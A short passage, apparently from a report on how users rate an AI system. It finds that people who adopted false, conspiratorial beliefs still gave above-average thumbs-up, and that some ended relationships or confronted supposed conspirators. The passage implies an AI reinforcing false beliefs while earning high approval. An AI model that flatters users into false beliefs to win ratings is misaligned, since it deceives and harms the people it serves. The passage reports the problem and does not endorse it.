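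People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They still gave a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even though some had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret. A customer can see that her new television lacks 8K resolution, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may take whatever happens next as further proof.
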